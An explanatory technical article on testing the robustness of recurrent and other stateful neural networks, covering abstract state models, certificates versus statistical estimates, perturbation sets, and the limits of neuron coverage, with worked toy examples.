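# Testing the robustness of recurrent and other stateful neural networks with abstract models of their state

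## What a stateful model is, and what it means to test its robustness

A stateful model is one whose output at each step depends on the current input and on a state carried over from earlier steps. The standard example is the recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence, a recording or a series of measurements one element at a time and passes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. A feedforward network takes in its whole input at once and keeps no state between inputs.

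Testing a network's robustness means checking whether small changes to its input change its answer. This is harder for a stateful model, because changing one word alters the hidden state, which can affect how the network handles every later word. Some researchers compute guaranteed bounds on what the network can do. Others run the network on many inputs, record the hidden states, sort them into a manageable number of groups, and study how the network moves between groups.

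### One function, applied again and again

Du, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Marble*, a method for estimating the robustness of recurrent networks, write such a network as a single function f:

(sᵢ₊₁, yᵢ) = f(sᵢ, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input element at position i, sᵢ is the hidden state before the network reads it, and yᵢ is the output. The initial state s₀ is a vector of zeros. The network applies the same function at every step, so if it processes the same word differently at two places in a text, the difference comes from the state.

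Their running example is a film review classifier that, after every word, outputs 0 for a negative opinion and 1 for a positive one. Suppose it reads "I like that movie".

1. It starts from s₀, reads "I", moves to s₁ and outputs 0. Nothing favourable has come up yet, and the classifier has only two labels to choose from.
2. From s₁ it reads "like", moves to s₂ and outputs 1.
3. From s₂ it reads "that", moves to s₃ and again outputs 1. The word "that" holds no opinion. The positive output rests on what s₂ retains of "like".

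The network processes "movie" in the same way, and its last output serves as the verdict on the review. The sequence of hidden states and outputs that one input produces is its trace. The film review networks in the Marble experiments had 300 hidden nodes, and the 25,000 training reviews averaged about 256 words, so the traces for one network contain about 6.4 million hidden states of 300 numbers each. Nobody can inspect that many states directly, so researchers want a smaller model.

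### Gates, and recurrences without them

In the simplest recurrent network, the new state is a weighted sum of the old state and the input, passed through a squashing function. Such networks are hard to train on long sequences because the training signal shrinks towards zero or grows very large as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) ease this problem with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes the gates from the current input and the previous hidden state, then multiplies parts of its memory by them.

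An LSTM carries two vectors, a hidden state and a longer-lived cell state, and sᵢ in the formula above stands for both together. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate sets how much new content enters it, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state goes into the hidden state. If the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0 when the LSTM reads a word like "that", the cell state barely changes. A GRU has one state vector and two gates. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into a proposed new state, and the update gate sets the mix of the old and proposed states.

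State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, drop the dependence of the gates on the state. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, write the update of one number in the state as

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where, in Mamba, the decay aₜ lies between 0 and 1. Both aₜ and uₜ depend on the layer's recent inputs and never on h. This matters for robustness. If something shifts h by 1 and the later inputs to the layer stay the same, a constant decay of 0.9 leaves a shift of 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. No such simple account works for an LSTM or a GRU, since the shifted state also shifts the later gates. It works only within a single layer of a state-space model, too: in a stack, the changed output of one layer is a changed input to the next.

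### Attacks, certificates and estimates

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that makes a network answer wrongly. The change is often too small for a person to notice or care about. Recurrent networks are as vulnerable to adversarial examples as image classifiers are. Du and colleagues cite a toxic-comment detector that people can evade by changing a single word.

Any claim about robustness depends on a perturbation set, which is the set of changed inputs that the analysis allows. In a worked example by Du and colleagues, the input is the review "I really like that movie", and "that" may change to "the" or "this". The output right after the changed word stays 1 with "this" but becomes 0 with "the".

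An attack searches the perturbation set for a member that changes the answer. Here it succeeds with "the", and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of robustness. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a better one might have succeeded.

A certificate is a proof that no member of the set changes the answer. No certificate exists in this case, and with three candidate words one could establish this by trying them all. Realistic sets are far too big to enumerate, and when the inputs are sounds or sensor readings, the sets are infinite.

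A statistical estimate measures how often a random change to the input changes the output. If each of the three words, including "that", has probability 1/3, the output stays the same with probability 2/3.

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks and certificates as upper and lower bounds on the smallest distortion that changes the network's answer, which applies where changes to the input have a measurable size. If an attack succeeds at a distortion of 0.08 and a certificate covers everything up to 0.03, the true threshold lies between the two. Finding it exactly is NP-hard even for feedforward networks with the common ReLU activation, so most certification methods settle for a safe lower bound. These methods are sound, meaning they never declare a network robust on an input where it is not. However, they often fail to certify inputs on which the network is robust, so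 a failure to certify is not evidence of fragility.

A method labelled as verification does not always provide a guarantee. Ko and colleagues list CLEVER, a score for the smallest harmful distortion, among the verification methods, but note that it comes without one. Even a real certificate applies only to a mathematical description of the network. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the network in exact real arithmetic, not to a deployed version that rounds to 32 bits.

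Du and colleagues argue that, for text, the smallest harmful distortion depends heavily on how sparsely the words are distributed, so they instead estimate how likely a change within a given range is to alter the answer. This estimate is useful for typing errors or background noise, but it is less reassuring against an opponent, who does not choose changes at random. If one allowed change in a thousand flips the answer, a test of 1,000 random changes will miss it about 37% of the time, and the model will appear perfectly robust, while an opponent needs to find it only once. The estimate also depends on the probabilities that the analyst assigns to the different changes, and this modelling choice can be a poor one.

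### Two meanings of "abstraction"

People who compute certificates and people who compute estimates both talk about "abstracting" the network, but they mean different things by it.

In work on certificates, an abstraction is a set guaranteed to contain every state the network can reach. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The method replaces each set of possible states with a simple shape, such as a box, that contains it. For example, suppose a toy network's state is a single number that starts at 0 and follows the update h → 0.5h + x, with inputs x between −1 and 1. The state must lie in [−1, 1] after one step, in [−1.5, 1.5] after two and in [−1.75, 1.75] after three, and it can never leave [−2, 2]. If the network gives the same answer for every state in the final range, that is a certificate that no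 inputs between −1 and 1 can change the answer. In larger networks, the shapes tend to be wider than the true set of states. The extra width can prevent a certificate, but it cannot produce a false one.

In DeepStellar, Marble and similar methods, an abstraction is a statistical summary of recorded behaviour. Suppose we run the toy network on three input sequences and every state it reaches lies between −0.6 and 1.2. A summary of these runs does not include the state −1.5, although the network reaches it on the inputs −1, −1.

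Du, Xie and colleagues write in *DeepStellar* that their abstract model "over-approximates the observed traces". The model merges nearby states, so it allows combinations of moves that no single recording contains. But it omits any move between groups of states that no recorded input caused. It is therefore not necessarily an enclosure of everything the network can do, which is what "over-approximation" usually means. A model of this kind can support an estimate or suggest where to aim an attack, but it cannot provide a certificate unless someone separately proves that nothing is missing.

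### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

Such a summary is usually a Markov chain, which is a set of states with the probabilities of moving from each state to each of the others. These probabilities depend only on the current state. Suppose an analyst sorts the review classifier's recorded hidden states into two groups and treats each group as a single abstract state, N for those that lean negative and P for those that lean positive. The invented counts below cover 100 recorded moves out of N.

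| Word read in N | Stayed in N | Moved to P |
|---|---|---|
| Word of praise | 4 | 36 |
| Any other word | 56 | 4 |
| All words | 60 | 40 |

The chain uses only the bottom row and gives a probability of 0.4 for the move from N to P. If 90 of 100 moves from P stayed in P, the chance of being in P two steps after N is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6.

A Markov decision process (MDP) keeps the upper rows separate. Its transition probabilities depend on both the current state and an input, so the move from N to P has probability 0.9 on a word of praise and about 0.07 on any other word. The name comes from planning problems, in which a decision-maker picks the input at each step, but here the text supplies it. Keeping the inputs separate is of some use for testing how the network responds when the input changes, because a plain chain averages over the inputs. DeepStellar uses a chain, while Marble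 uses an MDP that also stores, for each pair of abstract state and input, how the outputs are distributed when the input changes at random.

The same state and the same word always lead to the same next state under f, so the model's probabilities come only from grouping the hidden states. The same word can move two hidden states in N to different groups, and the model records only how often each move occurred. Grouping also makes the Markov property an assumption. The model uses the same probabilities for every visit to N, whether the review has just begun or ten words of complaint have gone before, even though the real hidden states in those two cases may be quite far apart. Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer recorded moves per group for estimating the probabilities.

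### From extracted automata to current models

Reducing a recurrent network to a small machine is an older idea than testing its robustness. In 1996 Omlin and Giles extracted finite automata, machines with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, by cutting each dimension of the hidden state into q equal intervals and exploring the moves between the resulting cells. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) points out that they demonstrated this on networks with 8 hidden values and that the method does not scale. Even with q = 2, eight values give 256 cells, while 300 values give about 10⁹⁰. However, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) observes that every extraction procedure has to divide the state space, directly or indirectly. Much of the later work is a search for better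 ways to divide it.

*DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, December 2018) brought the idea to software testing. It compressed the hidden states to a few dimensions before laying the grid, built an MDP from the recorded moves, and used the MDP to measure how much of a speech recogniser's behaviour a set of tests had exercised. These measures were the first test criteria designed for recurrent networks. In May 2019, *POPQORN* supplied the first certified robustness bounds for simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. In August 2019, *DeepStellar* used a Markov chain and introduced a way to flag adversarial inputs. In September 2020, *Marble* used an algorithm that splits groups of states wherever the robustness estimates are too far off. The same six researchers wrote *DeepCruiser*, *DeepStellar* and *Marble*, so agreement among them is weaker support than agreement among independent groups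 would be.

Recurrent networks no longer dominate commercial speech and language processing, as they did when this work began, but they are still widely used. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) reports that operational river-flow forecasting still relies mainly on recurrent models, although its own Transformer, a non-recurrent design, matched or beat the recurrent baselines. In language models, recurrent layers have returned alongside attention layers, which look up stored entries for earlier pieces of text. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 17 of 27 model releases from 2026 as hybrids, compared with none of six from 2022 and 2023. This count overstates the return of recurrence because it includes models that only mix different kinds of attention, but the widely used Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 do combine a recurrent state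 with full attention. On 30 November 2026, the research institute Ai2 released five small open language models whose layers are 80% recurrent, according to its *Introducing Olmicro*. The attention layers in such a hybrid keep adding entries as the text grows, so a hidden state of fixed length is only part of what the model carries from one step to the next.

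## Stating the robustness question for a sequence

An image classifier takes in its whole input at once, so an analyst can state the robustness question by saying how far the pixels may change. For a stateful model, the analyst has to specify which elements of the sequence may change, by what rule, which hidden state the network starts from, and at which later step to read the output. A robustness figure means little without all four, because different choices can make the same network look robust or fragile.

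### What the analyst has to fix

Researchers often call each element of a sequence a frame, whether it is a word, a slice of sound or a video image. The narrowest analysis lets only one frame change. For text, *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses R for the maximum number of words an attacker may replace in a sentence of L words. It mostly covers the hardest case, R = L, where the attacker may replace every word.

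For numerical inputs, the rule of change is usually a norm ball, the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. Setting p = ∞ limits the largest change to any one number, p = 2 limits the straight-line distance between x and x′, and p = 1 limits the sum of the absolute changes. Ko and colleagues give every frame its own ball of radius ε and note that the total distortion over m frames can then reach m^(1/p) × ε. With 256 frames and p = 2 this is 16ε, so a radius per frame must be converted before it can be compared with a radius for the whole sequence.

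For words, the usual rule allows replacements from a list of synonyms, and how the list is made matters. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, start from each word's eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms far apart, then use a language model to remove replacements that don't fit the sentence. Ye and colleagues also correct their vectors for antonyms. Du and colleagues group words whose vectors in GloVe, a standard collection, have a cosine similarity above 0.75, and mention no such correction. Words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so their uncorrected vectors can be close. If "good" and "bad" end up in one group, a classifier that correctly changes its verdict when one replaces the other is counted as less robust.

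The list should also depend only on the original text. In an earlier scheme, the attacker replaced words one at a time, and each replacement could change which others were allowed. Jia and colleagues object that this makes the set of allowed texts hard to define.

Besides replacing parts of the input, attackers can insert, delete and swap words or characters, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*. An inserted word moves every later word along by one place, which makes it unclear which outputs to compare. The definitions below cover only replacements.

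The starting state is usually a vector of zeros, as it is in Marble. This suits a film review, which has a clear beginning. A system that processes a continuous stream may instead start each stretch from the final state of the previous one. A review classifier produces its output after the last word, while a controller acts on its output at every step, so even a brief error may matter.

### Two networks with one number of memory

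A network whose state is a single number h shows how much depends on the state. Let its update be h → tanh(3h + x), where x is the input and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The state starts at h = 0. The first input and the input at step 20 are both +0.1, and all the others are 0.

The state climbs from 0 through 0.10, 0.29, 0.70 and 0.97, and settles at about 0.995. If the first input is −0.1 instead, the state goes through the same values with a minus sign and settles at −0.995, where it stays unless a much larger input dislodges it. But if the first input stays at +0.1 and the input at step 20 changes to −0.1, the state at that step is 0.994 instead of 0.996, and the difference soon vanishes.

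By comparison, under the update h → 0.9h + x, the constant decay described earlier, a change fades at the same rate wherever in the sequence it happens. The table gives the gap between the original and changed runs, where the change is always from +0.1 to −0.1.

| Update and place of the change | Gap at once | 10 steps later | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(3h + x), step 1 | 0.199 | 1.990 | 1.990 |
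| tanh(3h + x), step 20 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.9h + x, either step | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.001 |

The feedback weight of 3 explains the first two rows. Near h = 0, tanh is almost a straight line with slope 1, so each step roughly triples a small gap. Near h = 0.995, tanh is almost flat, and each step cuts a small gap to about 3% of its size. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) derives the general rule for a family of cells that includes this one. With a feedback weight above 1 and no input, such a cell has two stable states, and the sign of its current state determines which one it settles in.

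*Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) defines a recurrence as stable if, for some fixed λ below 1, applying the same input to any two states leaves the next states at most λ times as far apart. The decay network is stable with λ = 0.9. The tanh network is not stable, although for most of a sequence it shrinks differences much faster than the decay network does. A tester who altered only late inputs would therefore find the tanh network almost perfectly robust.

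The starting state matters just as much. If the same tanh network starts at 0.05 instead of 0, a first input of −0.1 gives tanh(0.15 − 0.1), which is still positive. The state then climbs to +0.995 whichever sign the first input has, so the weakness is gone. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) gives a condition under which the effect of a recurrent model's starting state decays exponentially, and the condition can apply to linear state-space recurrences, GRUs and LSTMs. In a model that meets it, the starting state mainly affects the early outputs. Ordinary training does not enforce such a condition, and no network with two stable states can meet it.

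Even in a network where the effect of earlier inputs fades, a small gap can change the answer if the state is close to a decision threshold. The decay network has a gap of 0.001 after fifty steps, which changes the answer only if the threshold lies within that gap.

Trained networks are also more sensitive to changes at some points in a sequence than at others. Ko and colleagues trained LSTMs to recognise handwritten digits from successive pen movements, and computed a certified radius for each movement with the others held fixed. Later movements tended to have larger radii than earlier ones, which they attribute to a movement affecting only what comes after it. The method may account for part of this pattern, because a certified radius is only a lower bound on the true one, and the bounds for an early change pass through more steps, each of which can make them less precise. The starting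 point also had a fairly large radius in one of their examples, so earlier inputs are not reliably the more sensitive ones.

### The mutation function and k-step pointwise robustness

Du and colleagues turn these choices into a computable quantity. Their mutation function μ assigns each input element x a probability distribution over its possible replacements, where μ(x, x′) is the probability that x becomes x′. The distribution may be uniform over a norm ball or a list of synonyms, or it may follow the frequencies of real typing errors.

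The k-step pointwise robustness at position i is the probability that the output k steps later stays the same when μ changes the element xᵢ and nothing else:

γₖ(x, i) = Σ μ(xᵢ, x′), summed over every x′ that leaves yᵢ₊ₖ unchanged

Here x is the whole input sequence, and yᵢ₊ₖ is the output at position i + k. When k = 0, yᵢ₊ₖ is the output the network gives when it reads the changed element.

In the earlier example, "I really like that movie", the word "that" is at position 3, counting from 0. Each of "the", "that" and "this" has probability 1/3, and only "the" changes the output, so two of the three terms count:

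γ₀(x, 3) = μ(that, that) + μ(that, this) = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3

One of these terms is the original word, which cannot change anything. If the mutation function always picked a different word, the robustness would be 1/2. Under Du and colleagues' convention, a word with one synonym scores at least 1/2, a word with five synonyms scores at least 1/6, and a word with no synonyms always scores 1. Part of the difference between two words' scores may therefore come from how many synonyms each has.

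The choice of k can change the result. Suppose the tanh network outputs 1 when h is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the mutation function sets the first input to +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. With +0.1, the first two outputs are 0 and all later ones are 1. With −0.1, every output is 0. So γ₀ and γ₁ are both 1, while γₖ is 1/2 for every k from 2 onwards. A 0-step measurement therefore gives the first input a perfect score, even though that input determines every output from the third onwards.

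The reverse happens in the decay network if it outputs 1 when h is above 0.05. With the same two first inputs and zeros afterwards, the outputs differ immediately, but from k = 7 both are 0 and the robustness is 1.

For the verdict on a review of n words, k should be n − 1 − i, the number of words still to come. At the first word of a 256-word review, k is 255. Du and colleagues define robustness for any k but estimate it from their Markov decision process only at k = 0, and leave the effect of k to future work. Their scores therefore describe how each word affects the classifier's prediction immediately after that word, which may differ from its effect on the verdict.

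### A safe radius or a probability of no change

Ko and colleagues measure robustness as a radius, the largest ε for which they can prove that no change to the input within the ε-ball alters the network's answer. Du and colleagues measure it as a probability. Which measure is more suitable depends on the input and the threat.

A radius works well for sensor readings and sound, where almost any point near the original is a possible input. It also holds against a deliberate attacker who stays inside the ball. It is less suited to words, because a network receives each word as a vector of perhaps 300 numbers, and the vocabulary is a set of isolated points in that space. Suppose that the nearest words to "that" are "this", at a distance of 4, and "the", at a distance of 5, and that the certified radius around "that" is 1.5. The ball then contains no other word, so the certificate covers no replacements.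 The point that limits the radius may not correspond to a word either, in which case no text can produce it.

The usefulness of a radius also depends on how many words lie within it. A radius of 1.5 is a useful guarantee for a word with ten synonyms inside the ball, but not for a word with no close neighbours. Because of this sparsity, Du and colleagues rejected the smallest harmful distortion as a measure for text. Radii may still roughly indicate which words matter. In two questions that Ko and colleagues tested on a question classifier, the three words with the smallest radii included "name" where the question asked for an entity and "mountain" where it asked for a location.

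Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the ball with the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the listed synonyms. A certificate for the box covers every word on the list, but it must also cover the points in the box that are not words, so certification can fail even when every listed synonym is harmless.

A probability deals with the words themselves, but even when computed exactly, it has the weakness against a deliberate attacker noted earlier. In a 256-word review where every word has five synonyms, there are 256 × 5 = 1,280 ways to replace one word. If exactly one of them changes the verdict and k is set to reach the last word, one position has a robustness of 5/6 and the other 255 have a robustness of 1, so the average is 0.9993. But an attacker who can try all 1,280 replacements is certain to succeed.

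The two kinds of answer agree only when the robustness is 1. If μ gives every listed word a nonzero probability, an exact robustness of 1 certifies, for that position and that step, that no listed replacement changes the output, but an estimate of 1 from random samples does not.

Choosing the changes deliberately makes a large difference in practice. Ye and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model that is not recurrent, to classify film reviews. When they ran a published word-substitution attack on it, its accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%.

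### One changed position or many

Ko and colleagues and Du and colleagues both concentrate on changes to a single word or frame. Ko and colleagues argue that the least noticeable attacks on text are those that change the fewest words, so it is useful to know how hard it is to change the answer by changing one word. Du and colleagues add that even well-trained recurrent networks tend to do badly when one frame changes, so testing single changes is demanding enough for now.

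There is good evidence that changing one frame can be enough to fool a recurrent classifier. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) attacked recurrent classifiers that identify the action in a 40-frame video. Changing one frame fooled the classifier on 59.7% of the videos, changing four on 91.8%, and changing eight on all of them. In several examples, the classifier also mislabelled later, unchanged frames, though in one example it labelled the last four correctly again.

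The attack made larger changes when it had fewer frames to work with, so these percentages do not isolate the effect of the number of frames. The mean change was 1.93 for one frame and 0.07 for all 40, although Wei and colleagues judged even the larger change invisible. Memory is also not the only weakness, since in a separate comparison a model that averages over frames was fooled 87.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a simple recurrent network and 100% for an LSTM and a GRU.

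Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *RNN-Guard* that robustness to simultaneous changes in all frames implies robustness to a change in any one frame, but that the converse is false. The perturbation set for all frames includes every input with one changed frame, but most of its inputs have several changed frames. A failure under a change to one frame therefore rules out robustness to changes in all frames, while a pass does not establish it.

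For the 256-word review with five synonyms per word, the sizes are as follows.

| Words that may change | Changed reviews |
|---|---|
| Exactly one | 1,280 |
| Exactly two | 816,000 |
| Exactly three | 345,440,000 |
| Any number | about 10¹⁹⁹ |

The last figure is 6²⁵⁶, since each word can stay as it is or become one of five others. Real lists are shorter for many words, but there are still too many variants to test. Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ variants for the film reviews in their tests and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. However, an analyst can run the network on all 1,280 single replacements and compute the robustness at every position exactly. For short synonym lists, then, the reason to estimate single-word robustness is that it is faster. Trying every variant becomes impossible only when many words change or the inputs are continuous.

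Changes that are harmless alone can also cause a failure together. Once the tanh network has settled at +0.995, and with all other inputs at 0, a single input of −2.9 leaves the state slightly positive, and it returns to +0.995. Six inputs of −1.5 in a row push the state below zero, and it settles at −0.995. A test of single changes up to 2.9 in size would miss this failure, even though each of the six changes is only about half that size.

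Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in trained networks. They adapted POPQORN into a training method that protects against changes to one frame, applied it to six recurrent networks that classify short film reviews, and then attacked all the frames at once. All six withstood the attack on fewer reviews than ordinarily trained networks of the same design. The smaller LSTM withstood it on 30.1% of reviews, compared with 30.3% after ordinary training, and the larger GRU on 12.7%, compared with 44.9%. When trained against changes to all frames, the smaller LSTM withstood the attack on 56.8% of reviews. POPQORN was designed to measure robustness, not to train networks, so these results do not cast doubt on its measurements. They suggest that training a network to withstand changes to one frame does not necessarily protect it against changes to many.

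Published figures for longer film reviews differ widely, probably mostly because the groups asked different questions. Du and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen word with a random synonym, which changed the verdict on 1.7% of reviews. Jia and colleagues allowed an attacker to choose the replacements deliberately and to replace every word, and normally trained models classified only 8% of reviews correctly. The networks and synonym lists also differed, so the comparison is only rough.

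## Where tests built for feedforward networks fall short

A tester can use tools built for feedforward networks on a recurrent network by unrolling it. If every input has exactly three elements, the network applies f three times, so the tester can rewrite it as a feedforward network with three copies of f in a row. The copies have the same weights, and each takes in the previous copy's state and the next input element. For a fixed input length, the unrolled network gives the same output as the original on every input, so both have the same adversarial examples. Gradient-based attacks also work, because training already propagates errors back through the same chain of copies.

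Unrolling therefore preserves the network's behavior at that length. Measuring whether a set of tests has exercised enough of the network is harder, because the usual measures assume a fixed set of neurons.

### Neuron coverage on an unrolled network

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. This is nearly useless for neural networks, which run the same code on almost any input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input reached 100% code coverage in most of the systems they tested, while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

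coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

Testers usually rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold t, and the choice of t greatly affects coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports average coverage across eight image networks of 86% at t = 0 and 1% at t = 0.75 on the same unaltered images.

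A recurrent network might have two neurons, a and b, and take an input of 0 or 1 at each step. Neuron a copies the current input, and b copies the value a had one step earlier. The network outputs 1 if b is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Both neurons start at 0. The coverage threshold is also 0.5, applied to the neurons' values without rescaling.

| Input | a at steps 1, 2, 3 | b at steps 1, 2, 3 | Last output |
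|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The network has six neurons when unrolled for three steps. If each copy of a neuron counts separately, the input 1, 0, 0 activates two of the six, a coverage of 33%. With three more zeros at the end of the input, the unrolled network has twelve neurons but still only two are activated, so coverage drops to 17% just because the input is longer. A score of 60% on short reviews therefore can't be compared with a score of 40% on long ones.

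Worse, adding a test can lower the score. The input 1, 1, 1 alone gives 5/6. If the tester adds a second test of six zeros, the total rises to twelve neurons and coverage falls to 5/12. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a coverage measure should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. They were criticising a newer measure based on how widely neuron outputs vary, and they note that a simple threshold guarantees the first two properties. That guarantee holds only while the set of neurons stays fixed. A tester can restore it by choosing a maximum input length in advance, but short inputs then leave the later copies untouched, and the measure doesn't apply to longer inputs.

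Separate counting has another weakness, even at a fixed length. The copy of b at step 1 can never activate because the network starts from zero, so the highest possible score for three steps is 5/6. The test 1, 1, 1 alone reaches that score. The other seven inputs then add nothing, even though one of them, 1, 0, 0, is the only input in the table that makes the last output 0.

The alternative is to merge the copies and count a neuron as active if it activates at any step. The total is then two for inputs of any length. But the inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0 both score 100%, so after running one, the tester has no reason to run the other, even though the network's outputs for them differ. Averaging each neuron's output over the steps doesn't help, since both neurons average 1/3 on both inputs. Averaging is nonetheless current practice for language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues,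 2026), for example, averages over all the tokens of a text, by analogy with how testers of image networks average over positions in an image.

One compromise between the two is *testRNN* (2019), a testing tool for LSTMs. It turns the changes in the hidden state over a chosen stretch of steps into a string of symbols and measures what share of the possible strings the tests produce. This keeps the order of events, but the number of possible strings grows quickly. With three symbols and a stretch of 50 steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible strings, so the stretch has to be short or the symbols very coarse.

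### Layers without a fixed role

Du and colleagues raise a further objection in *DeepStellar*. In a feedforward image classifier, early layers respond to edges and colours and later ones to noses or wheels, so activating a neuron in a particular layer tells the tester what kind of feature was exercised. In an unrolled recurrent network, the third layer is the third application of f. It processes "that" in "I like that movie" and "like" in "I really like that movie", so activating one of its neurons has no fixed meaning across inputs.

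The objection is strongest for text and speech, where the same content can appear at any position. It is weaker when position itself has meaning, as when a network reads every image from the top row to the bottom.

In *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues also object that unrolling "ignores the internal states" of the network. This is not literally true, because the unrolled network computes exactly the same states. But a measure that treats each neuron separately does miss which combination of values the network carried from one step to the next. A more practical problem is size. One of the film review networks described earlier has 300 hidden nodes, and unrolling it on a 256-word review produces a network with 76,800. The same growth affects certification tools, which lose precision as the network gets larger.

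### A recurrent steering model

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) is one well-known attempt to apply neuron coverage to a recurrent network by unrolling it. It tested three of the best entries in a self-driving competition, each of which computes a steering angle from camera images. Two are purely convolutional networks, which are feedforward and apply the same small filters across the whole image. The third, Chauffeur, uses a convolutional part to extract features from each image and an LSTM to compute the angle from the features of the last 100 images. Tian and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 and counted each unrolled copy of an LSTM neuron as a separate neuron.

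They then altered 1,000 images in seven ways, including blurring, rotation and brightness changes, and recorded which neurons each altered image activated. The two parts of Chauffeur gave very different results.

| | Convolutional part | LSTM part |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons listed | 1,427 | 513 |
| Extra neurons activated, median for each kind of change | 1 to 199 | 0 to 2 |
| Median difference between the sets that two changes activate | 0.53 | 0.002 |
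| Rank correlation of coverage with steering angle | 0.28 | −0.10 |

The difference in the third row ranges from 0, when two altered versions of an image activate the same neurons, to 1, when they activate none in common. Tian and colleagues say the LSTM's figures are low because it keeps state from earlier inputs, so a single change to an image has little effect on coverage. Du and colleagues cite the results as a sign that criteria designed for feedforward networks may not suit recurrent ones.

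The LSTM's coverage may have barely increased because nearly all its neurons were already active. Rotation activated a median of 2 extra LSTM neurons, which Tian and colleagues report as an increase of 0.39%. That implies that roughly 510 of the 513 neurons were active before rotation. In the convolutional part, 199 extra neurons amounted to an increase of 134%, so only about 150 of the 1,427 were active at the start. The low threshold is a likely cause. An LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so after rescaling, a neuron with an output near 0 may land around 0.5 and count as active, whereas a ReLU neuron that is switched off stays at the bottom of the scale. The total of 513 is also hard to reconcile with 100 separate copies of each neuron, so the count may not have followed the stated definition.

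DeepTest also includes a search that combines several changes to an image and keeps the combinations that raise coverage. Unguided changes had reached 75% coverage of Chauffeur's convolutional part, and this search raised it to 88%. Tian and colleagues report no such result for the LSTM and leave raising its coverage to future work. Their experiments therefore don't establish whether coverage of a recurrent network's neurons can guide a search for faults. DeepTest did flag 650 steering errors by Chauffeur on images with simulated rain, but a tester can choose to add rain without measuring coverage.

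### A counter that stops at five

The two-neuron network shows that tests can look alike when they are not. A slightly different network shows how a real fault can escape. Suppose a network receives +1 when somebody enters a room and −1 when somebody leaves, and should output "empty" whenever nobody is inside. Its state c starts at 0 and follows the update

c → min(c + x, 5)

The output is "empty" when c is below 0.5 and "occupied" otherwise. A single ReLU neuron, g = max(0, 5 − c − x), is enough to compute the new state, which is 5 − g.

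The counter c can't go above 5, so it doesn't count a sixth person. When six people enter and five leave, c climbs to 5, stays there for one step, and then falls to 0. The network then outputs "empty" although one person is still in the room.

Exposing the fault takes at least eleven events, because the count first goes wrong when a sixth person enters, and the error reaches the output only after five people then leave. If nobody can leave an empty room, there are 525 possible sequences of one to ten arrivals and departures, and the network handles all of them correctly. It fails on only one of the 462 possible sequences of eleven events.

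Longer tests are not enough either. If people enter and leave in turn, the network stays correct however long the test runs. Six arrivals in a row push the counter past its limit, but the network still correctly outputs "occupied". The failure appears only after the room has been crowded and enough people have then left.

Neuron coverage does not reveal that such a test is missing. If two people enter, and then one leaves and one enters in turn, the state c alternates between 1 and 2, and g between 4 and 3. With a threshold of 0.5 and no rescaling, this one test activates every copy of both neurons at any length, so coverage is 100% whether the tester counts the copies separately or merges them. Saturation shows in g only as a drop to 0, and neuron coverage does not count switching a neuron off.

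Trained networks rarely have a limit as clear as this one. But the hidden state of an LSTM or a GRU consists of numbers between −1 and 1, so if a network stores a count in one of them, higher counts have to lie closer and closer together, and at some point the network will probably fail to distinguish them. The count at which this happens depends on the training, and a tester who runs only inputs of typical length may never find it.

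### Doubts about neuron coverage itself

Neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults in feedforward networks too, so recurrence does not explain all of these shortcomings. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults earlier work credited to high coverage were more likely found by the adversarial search that produced the tests. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation directly with ordinary gradient-based attacks and showed that it was less effective at finding adversarial examples.

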